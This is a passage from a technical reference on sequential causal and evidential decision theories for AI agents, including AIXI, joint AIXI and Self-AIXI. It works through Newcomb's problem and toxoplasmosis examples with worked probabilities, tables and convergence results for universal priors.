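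The same error can occur when a language model writes part of a conversation and then reads it back as context. The person who wrote a sentence in the training data may have known something that the model doesn't. If the model generates a similar sentence and treats it as that person's words, it can infer facts from its own guess. Ortega and colleagues' paper begins with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. They expect the error to be small when the other side of the conversation reveals most of the missing information.

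A 2021 paper describes training a model to treat its actions as interventions by letting it act and then asking an expert what the right action would have been. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, while the model's own action stays in the history. Recordings alone aren't enough, because if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened after the model's action. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation with a different hidden state. The paper described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

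An agent should learn about a hidden state from its own past action only if that state helped produce the action. The agent that petted the kitten may be right to treat its action as evidence, because the parasite is assumed to have influenced its choice. The imitating model in the prize example would be mistaken to do the same, because the hidden state influenced the expert's choices but not the model's.

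SCDT assumes that the action probabilities in μ describe the agent's own actions. If the agent would have petted the kitten with or without the infection, the general population's figures of 0.8 and 0.2 don't apply to it, and petting shouldn't change its belief about whether it is infected. AIXI assumes that nothing hidden in the environment influences its actions, so it can't make the imitating model's mistake, but it can't learn from its actions when they are symptoms either.

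The two evidential theories, SAEDT and SPEDT, also condition on past actions. They differ from each other only over planned ones.

| | Past actions | Present action | Planned future actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Inputs to the model, not evidence | Input to the model, not evidence | Inputs to the model, not evidence |
| SCDT | Evidence | Intervention for the next percept, evidence for later ones | Each is an intervention for the percept right after it and evidence for later ones |
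| SAEDT | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence only for the percepts that follow them |
| SPEDT | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence for earlier percepts as well as later ones |

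## Sequential evidential decision theory: the next action or the whole policy

An evidential agent treats the action it is about to take as evidence about the hidden state. If it has a plan for its later actions, it could treat the plan as evidence too. For instance, an agent that plans to take only the opaque box tomorrow has some reason to think the box is full today. Everitt and colleagues define one theory that ignores this kind of evidence and one that uses it.

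Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions only on the next action. For a policy π, the value of taking action a after history h is

V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(hae, a′)], with a′ = π(hae)

This is SCDT's formula with ordinary conditioning in place of do(a). (Joint AIXI, the variant of AIXI that models its own actions, plans in the same way.)

Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) conditions on the rest of the plan as well:

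V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(hae, a′)]

As with SCDT, the policy must be optimal and time-consistent, so the agent considers only plans it will keep. At the last step there is no plan left to condition on, so the two theories agree.

### Turning a policy into an event

To condition on π, the agent needs a probability for it, but μ assigns probabilities only to hidden states, actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues therefore replace the policy with an event that μ does cover, the set of all histories in which every action, from the next step to the end of the agent's life, is the one π would pick at that point. This requires a fixed lifetime, because the event of following a policy forever usually has probability zero, and the agent can't condition on that.

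Under this definition, the probability of each possible next percept is SAEDT's probability multiplied by the probability that the agent's later actions will match π after that percept, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Percepts after which the agent is likely, according to the model, to follow π therefore become more likely than under SAEDT, and the others become less likely.

A history has to match the policy only in the situations that occur in it. The policy specifies a response to every possible percept, but a history contains just one percept per step, so most of those responses are never used.

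### Newcomb's problem with a look inside

Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Looking is free, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty. In the model, the agent looks with probability 0.5 whatever is in the box, so the decision to look is not evidence about its contents. The agent's choice also matches the predictor's forecast 99% of the time in the model, whether or not the agent has looked.

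There are six policies, because an agent that looks can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. Everitt and colleagues give these values in dollars:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, then take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
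| Look, then take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

SAEDT and SPEDT differ on the first two rows. Under SAEDT, an agent that looks has an even chance of seeing a full box. Once it has seen the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, so looking and then taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000.

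SPEDT also uses the planned choice when predicting what the agent will see. The model says that the agent takes one box with probability 0.99 after seeing a full box and 0.01 after seeing an empty one. Conditional on the plan to take one box either way, the probability of seeing a full box is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and the plan is worth $990,000. In the third and fourth rows, the planned response is equally likely after either sight (0.99 in the third row, 0.01 in the fourth), so the plan provides no evidence.

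An SPEDT agent can't adopt the plan in the first row, though, because it wouldn't keep to it. Once it has looked, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, whether the box is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing). It therefore takes both, as an SAEDT agent would. The only plan it would keep after looking is the one in the second row, which SPEDT values at $11,000. Both evidential agents choose not to look and then take one box.

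Subtracting the second row from the fifth shows that the SAEDT agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the SPEDT agent up to $979,000. The SCDT agent takes both boxes anyway and doesn't care whether it looks.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Ian Wells describes the same situation with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and calculates that an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This is the figure for SPEDT, while an SAEDT agent would pay up to $399,000. Wells's agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, so looking is already bad news. An SAEDT agent doesn't receive this news until it has seen the box.

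This behaviour conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so has almost no downside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. An evidential agent can reply that looking does have a downside for an agent like itself, because agents that look tend to find an empty box. But the predictor settled the box's contents before the agent decided whether to look, so not looking doesn't change them.

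### A doctor before the kitten

SAEDT and SPEDT make the same choices in Newcomb's problem with a look inside, so Everitt and colleagues separate them with a second example, a two-step version of the toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have the parasite. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 units and removes any infection. An infected agent that skips the doctor falls ill at once with probability 0.8, losing 10 units, and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten.

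As before, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, and an infected agent that meets the kitten still loses 10 units. Leike and Everitt's code gives the following values:

| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, pet any kitten | −91/15 ≈ −6.07 | −131/19 ≈ −6.89 | −4.4 |
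| Skip the doctor, pet no kitten | −30/7 ≈ −4.29 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 | −5 |

An evidential agent that meets the kitten won't pet it. If the agent meets the kitten and refuses to pet it, the chance of infection is only 1/21, so refusing is worth −10/21, while petting is worth about −3.4. Knowing this, the agent must decide whether to skip the doctor.

The SAEDT agent has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of falling ill at once if it skips. Skipping is then worth

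0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7

which is slightly worse than the doctor's fee, so it sees the doctor.

The SPEDT agent also asks how likely its second action is after each percept. After meeting a kitten, the agent refuses to pet it with probability 0.7, averaged over infected and healthy agents. After falling ill, it takes its planned second action with probability 0.5. Reweighting gives a probability of falling ill of

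(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 10/31

and skipping is worth (10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31. This beats the doctor's fee, so the SPEDT agent stays at home. (The paper misprints 10/31 as 20/31 at one point, but the final calculation uses the right figure.)

Everitt and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the SPEDT agent takes into account that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. This is evidence against infection, which makes seeing the doctor less attractive. The SAEDT agent uses this evidence only when it meets the kitten.

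SAEDT's value is also strange. An agent that never pets loses 10 units if it is infected and nothing otherwise, so skipping should be worth −10 times the probability of infection. The agent's initial probability is 0.5, which would give −5, but SAEDT's value of −4.29 corresponds to 0.43. The agent has counted its future refusal as good news but has ignored the 30% chance, according to its own model, that it would pet the kitten and get bad news instead.

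### The second action of a sick agent

The SPEDT calculation uses a probability of 0.5 for the agent's second action after it falls ill, because Leike and Everitt give the two options equal probability. This action has no effect, but every history in the example needs two actions. The following test of their result is this reference's own calculation.

Let q be the probability of the meaningless action that the policy picks after the agent falls ill. SPEDT's value for skipping the doctor and refusing any kitten is then

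−(2q + 0.1) / (0.21 + 0.2q)

| q | Value of skipping | Implied probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | −3.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | −4.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | −4.87 | 0.49 |
| 1 | −5.12 | 0.51 |

The value drops below −4 once q exceeds about 0.617. A policy that picks such an action should include a visit to the doctor. At q = 0.7, the planned action is as likely after illness as after a kitten, and SPEDT's value equals SAEDT's.

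In the most natural model, a sick agent has nothing to decide, so its second action is certain apart from the tiny uncertainty that the theory requires, and q is close to 1. An SPEDT agent then sees the doctor, as an SAEDT agent does. It even assigns infection a slightly higher probability than before, although it has conditioned on a policy of leaving kittens alone.

This happens because an agent can agree with a policy it doesn't have. Most infected agents in the model fall ill before they meet a kitten, so they agree with the policy as long as they take the right meaningless action, whether or not they would have petted one. Healthy agents always meet a kitten, and a fifth of them violate the policy by petting it. With q near 1, the policy therefore excludes more healthy agents than infected ones.

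Suppose the agent could condition on its disposition not to pet. Every agent in the model would then need a disposition either to pet or not to pet, including those that never meet a kitten. If 80% of healthy agents and 20% of infected ones are disposed not to pet, the probability of infection given that disposition is 0.2. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, whatever a sick agent does afterwards. Everitt and colleagues' verbal argument fits this calculation better than it fits their definition. The calculation would require adding a variable for the disposition, like the decision rule in mechanised causal graphs.

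### Making bad news unlikely

Everitt and colleagues address a related worry, that an SPEDT agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They reply that most such plans wouldn't be time-consistent, because once it was raining, the improbable action would usually not be the best one.

The reply doesn't cover ties. Suppose that a sick agent's two meaningless actions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Neither affects its utility, so it can stick to a plan to take either one. If it plans the likely action, skipping the doctor is worth −4.87, so it should go. If it plans the unlikely one, skipping is worth −1.30, so it should stay at home. Both policies meet the definition of an optimal, time-consistent policy. The second has the higher value because planning to take the unlikely action when ill makes the agent confident that it won't fall ill.

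A small cost for the unlikely action would rule out this plan. But an improbable action can also be the best one, and then time consistency offers no protection. Say that a fair coin decides whether it rains. Rain would cost the agent 10 units, and insurance costs 3. If it rains, the best thing to do is to walk home, but the model gives this a probability of only 0.1. If it stays dry, the agent's best action has a probability of 0.9. SPEDT puts the chance of rain at

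(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

so it expects to lose 1 unit and declines the insurance. SAEDT and SCDT leave the chance of rain at 0.5 and buy it.

No hidden state links the agent to the weather in this example. Everitt and colleagues note that SPEDT can disagree with the other two theories even when there is only one hidden state. The rain example shows why this matters, because the agent distorts its forecast merely by planning a sensible response that was unlikely under its model, even though it isn't trying to influence the weather.

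SPEDT's results are therefore reliable only if the model predicts the agent's own actions well, even the unimportant ones. If the model predicted the planned action with near certainty after every percept, the reweighting would have almost no effect. SAEDT has less of this problem because it never uses a later action to predict an earlier percept.

### Five problems compared

Everitt and colleagues ran all three theories on five problems. The last column gives the choice they count as winning.

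| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse contract, one box | Refuse contract, one box | Sign contract, one box | Refuse contract, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes | Indifferent to looking, one box |
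| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet | See doctor, pet |

They conclude that SCDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories in the toxoplasmosis problems, so neither approach is the final answer.

The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. SPEDT's choice depends on the probability of a meaningless action. SAEDT would refuse to pet a kitten, but in the formal version of the problem an agent that has seen the doctor never meets one. The SAEDT agent loses 4 units and stays healthy, as the SCDT agent does.

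### What counts as winning

The last column reflects the view that a decision theory should be judged by how much utility it gets, however odd its decisions seem. Philosophers call the argument based on this view "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question one-boxers ask two-boxers. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) calls it the best-known argument for EDT.

The standard doesn't specify what to compare. If we compare the average outcomes of the people who make each choice, one-boxers win in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 against $11,000, but people who leave the kitten alone also win, with −2 against −7. If we instead hold the hidden state fixed and compare what each choice adds, petting the kitten wins by 1 unit, but taking both boxes also wins, by $1,000. Neither comparison gives both of the verdicts in the table.

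The parasite problem and Newcomb's problem differ when we compare decision theories instead of choices. Suppose that the parasite infects half of all agents, whichever theory they follow. Agents that follow EDT never pet and average −5, while those that follow CDT always pet and average −4. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor does respond to the agent's theory, so EDT agents average about $990,000 and CDT agents about $11,000.

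An evidential decision theorist has a good answer to the first half of this. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 don't apply to agents that all refuse the kitten, whether or not they are infected. An EDT agent that knew this would pet the kitten and average −4 too. So the loss comes from an inaccurate model, a case Everitt and colleagues meant to exclude.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) separates the two problems, without changing the figures, by considering which binding commitments a CDT agent would accept. If the agent is offered a commitment to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, it accepts. The predictor works out what the agent will decide, so the commitment causes a more favorable forecast. If the agent is offered a commitment to avoid the symptom of a disease, it declines. The presence of a lesion or a parasite doesn't depend on a prediction of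 the agent's decision, so the commitment won't make the agent any healthier. The paper's example of a symptom is smoking, in a world where a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and cancer.

### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists reply that being rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that someone chose well, because the predictor rewards irrationality. Wells supports this with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets a million dollars, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets a thousand. Blue is richer only because of what is in the box, and gives up $1,000 each time by not taking both. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers likewise have better opportunities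 than two-boxers but make worse use of them.

A blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?*, makes the point with air travel. First-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair. For example, a predictor could reward only agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the action it expects, regardless of how the agent reaches its decision, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

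Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another evidential answer, to the defence that two-boxers who got a thousand never had the chance to get more. He compares it with cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a second person stands ready to stop an agent from choosing differently but never has to step in. Ahmed argues that anyone who thinks the second person takes away the agent's opportunities, as defenders of such cases usually do, can't use the opportunity defence of two-boxing.

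The two sides are partly judging different things. Wells is right that if the predictor has left the box empty, a two-boxer couldn't have got the million by choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the million goes to agents whose way of deciding leads them to take one box. A causal decision theorist can accept both points, since before the prediction is made, CDT already favours acquiring a disposition to take one box.

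### Richer than an evidential agent

Even if wealth is the right test, EDT doesn't always pass it. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem with a look inside, the agent has to pay a small fee to avoid looking. Evidential agents pay and still end up richer than causal ones. But an agent that looked and then took one box regardless would be richer still, because it would nearly always find the million and wouldn't pay the fee. An agent that follows SPEDT values this plan at $990,000 but can't carry it out.

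Wells calls such an agent insane, since everyone can see that it leaves $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a similar choice in a version where both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do if it sees that both are full. They defend functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in the predictor's model of the agent. An agent that follows this theory takes only the million, even when it can see the other $1,000, and doesn't need to avoid information.

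Wells also offers a problem in which a predictor can't give anyone better opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for a pointless payment of $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay and has set a light:

- The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast was that the agent wouldn't pay.
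- The light is off if the box contains the bill and the forecast was that it would.
- In the other two cases, another coin toss decides.

The agent may look at the light for free before choosing, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

If the predictor is almost perfect, an evidential agent that sees the light will make the pointless payment whether the light is on or off. With the light on, paying means the box almost certainly contains the cheque, so the agent gains $3,000, while not paying is worth about $2,667. With the light off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and not paying about −$4,000. An evidential agent that foresees this spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

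Wells doesn't distinguish between SAEDT and SPEDT, but they choose differently in this problem. The figures that follow are this reference's own. SPEDT assigns looking and then paying a value of −$2,000, so it spends the money to avoid the light, like Wells's evidential agent. An SAEDT agent whose model assigns equal probability to paying and not paying expects the light to be on half the time. It assigns looking a value of about −$333, so it looks, makes the pointless payment and loses $2,000 on average. SPEDT does better here because it takes into account at the start what its later choice will reveal.

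One defence of EDT is that the evidential agent loses only because it can't bind itself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind itself either, and still does better. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* instead defends EDT by arguing that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each of them.

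## Universal priors over actions and percepts together

SAEDT and SPEDT assume that the agent already has an accurate joint model of its actions and percepts. An agent that has to learn this model could average over all programs, as AIXI does, but with programs that print whole histories of actions and percepts instead of reading the actions as input. When Hutter presented AIXI, he ruled out many other ways of defining the mixture but wrote that treating the actions as random variables "still seems possible". Wyeth and Hutter have since worked out how such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, would reason and what it could learn.

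### Joint AIXI

Solomonoff's universal distribution, M, is a mixture of joint models ρ. It includes every joint model whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below:

M(h) = Σ_ρ w_ρ · ρ(h)

Up to a constant factor, M(h) is also the total weight of the programs that print the history h without reading any input. The history contains both actions and percepts, and M treats them alike. To predict the next percept, joint AIXI divides one probability by another:

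M(e | h, a) = M(hae) / M(ha)

The agent then plans as AIXI does, but uses this prediction instead of ξ(e | h, a). M gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero and its designers don't have to add uncertainty about its actions by hand.

The prediction is again a weighted average of the models' predictions, but the weights are now

w_ρ(h, a) = w_ρ · ρ(h) · ρ(a | h) / M(ha)

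The formula printed in the paper omits the prior weight w_ρ, which the derivation requires. Joint AIXI's weights include a factor ρ(a | h) that AIXI's weights lack. When joint AIXI considers an action, this factor shifts weight toward models that assign it higher probability. Past actions have the same effect through ρ(h). Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI's predictions as a kind of SAEDT.

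They don't work through Newcomb's problem, but two joint models are enough to show the effect. In the first, the opaque box is full and the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. In the second, the box is empty and the agent takes both with probability 0.99. With equal weights, the values are the usual evidential ones. The agent may also have evidence about the box, for example from the predictor's notes, that makes the weights unequal:

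| Weight on the full-box model before acting | Joint AIXI's value for one box | Joint AIXI's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 0.0001 | $9,804 | $1,001 |
| 0.00001 | $989 | $1,000 |

AIXI takes both boxes in every row. Joint AIXI takes one box until the weight on the full-box model falls below about one in 99,000. Below that weight, the evidence from its choice is too weak to outweigh what it already knows, as it is for an SAEDT agent that has looked inside the box.

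When AIXI watches a predictor forecast the choices of 1,000 other agents, its own action still comes from a tape, so a program needs a special exception to ordinary physics to link that action to the forecast. Joint AIXI avoids this problem because its models print the agent's action themselves. They can use one rule for everybody, in which the same facts about a player produce both the choice and the forecast. Nobody has proved that such models would gain enough weight.

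### Intended actions as evidence

Joint AIXI plans many steps ahead, but its prediction of the next percept doesn't depend on what it intends to do afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted. They point to an alternative mixture, from Hutter's 2005 book, that can be seen as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance, as SPEDT does. They also report that this mixture violates the chronological condition, under which a later action can't change the probability of an earlier percept, though they haven't published the proof.

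Conditioning on later actions can easily break this condition. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a look inside, SPEDT's plan to take one box raises the probability of seeing a full box from 0.5 to 0.99. A mixture in which percepts depend on later actions in this way can't serve as an ordinary environment model.

### A self-model that leaves the world alone

An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about its environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, Self-AIXI. It is designed to avoid having to search through every possible sequence of future actions and percepts at each step, as AIXI does. Game-playing programs such as MuZero reduce this kind of work by training a policy to predict the actions their search recommends. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search with self-prediction.

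Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, ζ. After each step, it updates ξ using the percept and ζ using its own action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts. This action is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicted, and the agent updates ζ on it, so the predicted behavior can improve over time. In experiments with simple approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI approximation did better than the AIXI one in three environments and equally well in two.

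Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero, under two main assumptions. Self-AIXI's policy must be one of the candidates in ζ, and its behaviour must meet a technical condition on how it values actions it doesn't usually take. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a class of policies that meets the first assumption. They use a reflective oracle, which lets programs predict programs like themselves. They note that nobody has shown the second assumption holds for any choice of policies and environments.

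None of this makes Self-AIXI take one box, because its priors over policies and environments are independent. The policy's part therefore cancels, as in the derivation for AIXI, and leaves AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. Taking one box may convince Self-AIXI that it is a one-boxer, but it learns nothing about the box from this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that Self-AIXI doesn't consider itself part of its environment, despite having a self-model. Catt and colleagues regard the separation as a safety advantage, because people can inspect the agent's beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world.

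Self-AIXI's action is still evidence about what the agent will do next. Suppose that starting a course gives a reward of −3 and finishing it gives 5. The agent gives equal weight to two policies it might be following. The diligent policy starts with probability 0.9 and always finishes, while the lazy policy starts with probability 0.1 and never finishes. If the agent counts starting as evidence of diligence, it expects to finish with probability 0.9, and starting is worth 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5. If it doesn't, the probability of finishing stays at 0.5, and starting is worth −0.5.

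One equation in Catt and colleagues' paper gives the second answer, because it doesn't update the policy weights on the latest action. Wyeth and colleagues think this is a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper and would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. Their corrected definition gives the first answer, and they call the resulting agent evidential. That label fits how the agent predicts its own future actions, but in Newcomb's problem the corrected agent takes both boxes as well.

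### Conditioning before averaging

Joint AIXI averages its joint models and then conditions on the action. Wyeth and Hutter also consider doing this in the opposite order, which they suggest may be more natural. Each joint model is first converted into an action-conditioned one by keeping its predictions for percepts and discarding its predictions for actions. The converted models are then averaged using their prior weights:

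Σ_ρ w_ρ · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ρ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

| | Does the next action change the models' weights? | Can it be evidence within a model? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's mixture | No | No |
| Joint AIXI's mixture | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of converted models | No | Yes |

With only the full-box and empty-box models above, an agent using the converted mixture takes both boxes. After conversion, the first model predicts a full box whatever the agent does, the second predicts an empty one, and the action doesn't change their weights.

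Suppose the mixture also includes a model that tosses a fair coin and then behaves like one of these two. This changes nothing for joint AIXI, because the new model is an average of the others. But converting it produces a model that assigns a full box probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. A weight of only about 0.00102 on this model is enough to make the agent take one box, as with AIXI's action-reading program with a 1% error rate. The choice the converted mixture recommends therefore depends on whether uncertainty about the box is divided between models or contained within one, a weakness it shares with SCDT.

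Wyeth and Hutter prove that the converted mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. One mixture dominates another if it always gives the percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives them, which limits how much worse its predictions can be. The proof is short because M is one of the joint models in the average, and so is AIXI's mixture once a computable policy supplies the actions.

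Wyeth and Hutter remark that the converted mixture thus seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, while updating those weights by the standards of CDT. Suppose that the agent takes one box ten times and finds a million each time. A model that predicted each million with probability 0.99 gains weight by a factor of (0.99 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 926 relative to one that gave each million a probability of 0.5. How well either model predicted the agent's choices does not affect this factor.

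### A sequence that M expects to end

AIXI's predictions of its percepts become accurate whatever it does, because its models only have to predict percepts, whereas joint AIXI's models also have to predict its actions. Solomonoff proved that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the entire sequence, but joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that is harder to compute than any of its models. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

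In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already studied this pattern as a prediction problem, in which every second bit of a sequence copies the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. They were motivated by classification, where the images a program has to label may follow no computable distribution, even when a simple rule connects each image to its label.

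Lattimore and colleagues prove that M can fail to learn the copying rule. The failure comes from programs that stop printing. Because of them, M always gives some probability to the sequence ending, and an adversary can make this probability very large. For any number n, the adversary builds a string as follows:

1. Run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that print each possible continuation of the string so far.
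2. When the weight of one continuation rises above 2^(−n), add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Repeat for as long as this keeps happening.

Each added bit excludes more than 2^(−n) of the total weight, so the string must eventually stop growing. When it stops, neither continuation has a weight above 2^(−n). But the string has much more weight, because a short program that contains n can carry out the same procedure, print the string and then search forever for the next bit. With n = 100, the two continuations together have a weight of at most 2^(−99), while the string has a weight of around 2^(−13), up to a constant factor. M therefore assigns almost all of the string's weight to the case where no further bit follows.

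Joining such strings for larger and larger n, and writing every bit twice, produces a sequence that follows the copying rule. But M repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before a copy is due, so the probability of the correct copy doesn't converge to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter treat the first bit of each pair as the action and the copy as the percept. Joint AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of true percepts then goes to zero for some uncomputable sequence of actions. For instance, if M gave the correct percept a probability of 0.9 on 44 occasions, the product would be below 1%. AIXI's mixture contains a program that copies the action, so its probability for the true percepts always stays above a fixed positive bound. If that program is 20 bits long, the bound is about one in a million. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter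 conjecture that AIXI's doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either, since evidence from actions should sometimes improve predictions.

This failure is relatively mild because the missing probability goes to the sequence ending early, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues add that the probability of the correct copy never falls below some positive constant, so M can still be used to guess the next bit. But an agent that plans with M could choose badly. If one action yields a reward of 1 but M assigns only a 0.3 probability to any percept following it, and another yields a reward of 0.5 with a probability of 0.9, the agent prefers the second.

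### Removing the missing probability

Solomonoff's remedy was to normalise M by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities at each step. If M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6, the wrong bit 0.001 and an early end to the sequence 0.399, the normalised probability of the correct bit is 0.6 / 0.601 ≈ 0.998.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with this change, M learns every computable pattern of this kind. A pattern here is a computable rule that, at each point, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule's predictions are always right and it makes infinitely many of them, the normalised probability of the bits it predicts converges to 1, however irregular the rest of the sequence is.

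The proof compares the programs that get a predicted bit right with those that get it wrong. A program that gets it wrong can be cut off at its first mistake, so it counts only as a program that prints a particular finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, such programs have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the same string, including those that go on printing. The right bit therefore eventually outweighs the wrong one. Cutting programs off requires the rule to signal explicitly when it declines to predict. If it could decline by running forever, the proof would fail, and Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem would too.

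In a deterministic computable environment, each percept is a computable function of the history and the latest action, so Wyeth and Hutter can apply the theorem to show that normalised joint AIXI's percept predictions converge to certainty, whatever actions it takes. The result covers the copying environment and a repeated Newcomb's problem in which a perfect predictor makes the payout depend only on the choice.

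The positive result doesn't cover environments with real randomness, such as one in which pressing a button turns on a light with probability 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open and expected it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to it. The result also has no proven rate of convergence, whereas AIXI's predictions provably converge fast. Wyeth and Hutter say these difficulties justify Hutter's decision to give AIXI a separate mixture of action-conditioned models.

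### Joint AIXI's own choices

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make its unnormalised predictions fail. In the copying environment it has little reason to, because action 1 always gives more reward. An agent that settled on action 1 would produce an endless run of ones, which is computable, so Solomonoff's original theorem would apply and M would learn to predict it. To produce the adversary's sequence, the agent would have to follow an uncomputable pattern and give up reward. But a proof that joint AIXI avoids this would have to show that it settles on good actions in such environments, and Wyeth and Hutter don't have one.

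An agent may choose badly even if its predictions are accurate for the actions it takes. Hutter points out that AIXI also needs accurate predictions for the actions it rejects, which the convergence theorem for its mixture doesn't guarantee. The theorem for normalised joint AIXI has the same limitation, and treating actions as evidence can make the problem worse for that agent.

Suppose that joint AIXI has chosen action 1 in the copying environment for a long time. It gives a weight of 0.99 to an ordinary model, in which it chooses action 0 with probability 0.001 and gets nothing for it. The remaining 0.01 is on a model in which something has just changed, so that the agent chooses action 0 with probability 0.5 and gets a reward of 1. Conditional on action 0, the weight of the unusual model rises to

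(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

Joint AIXI therefore values action 0 at 0.83, while an agent whose weights didn't depend on the action would value it at 0.01. Soares and Fallenstein's agent had the same problem with cosmic rays, and joint AIXI can develop it just by forming a habit. The more probability its models assign to the usual action, the more its estimate for any other action comes from models in which something strange has happened.
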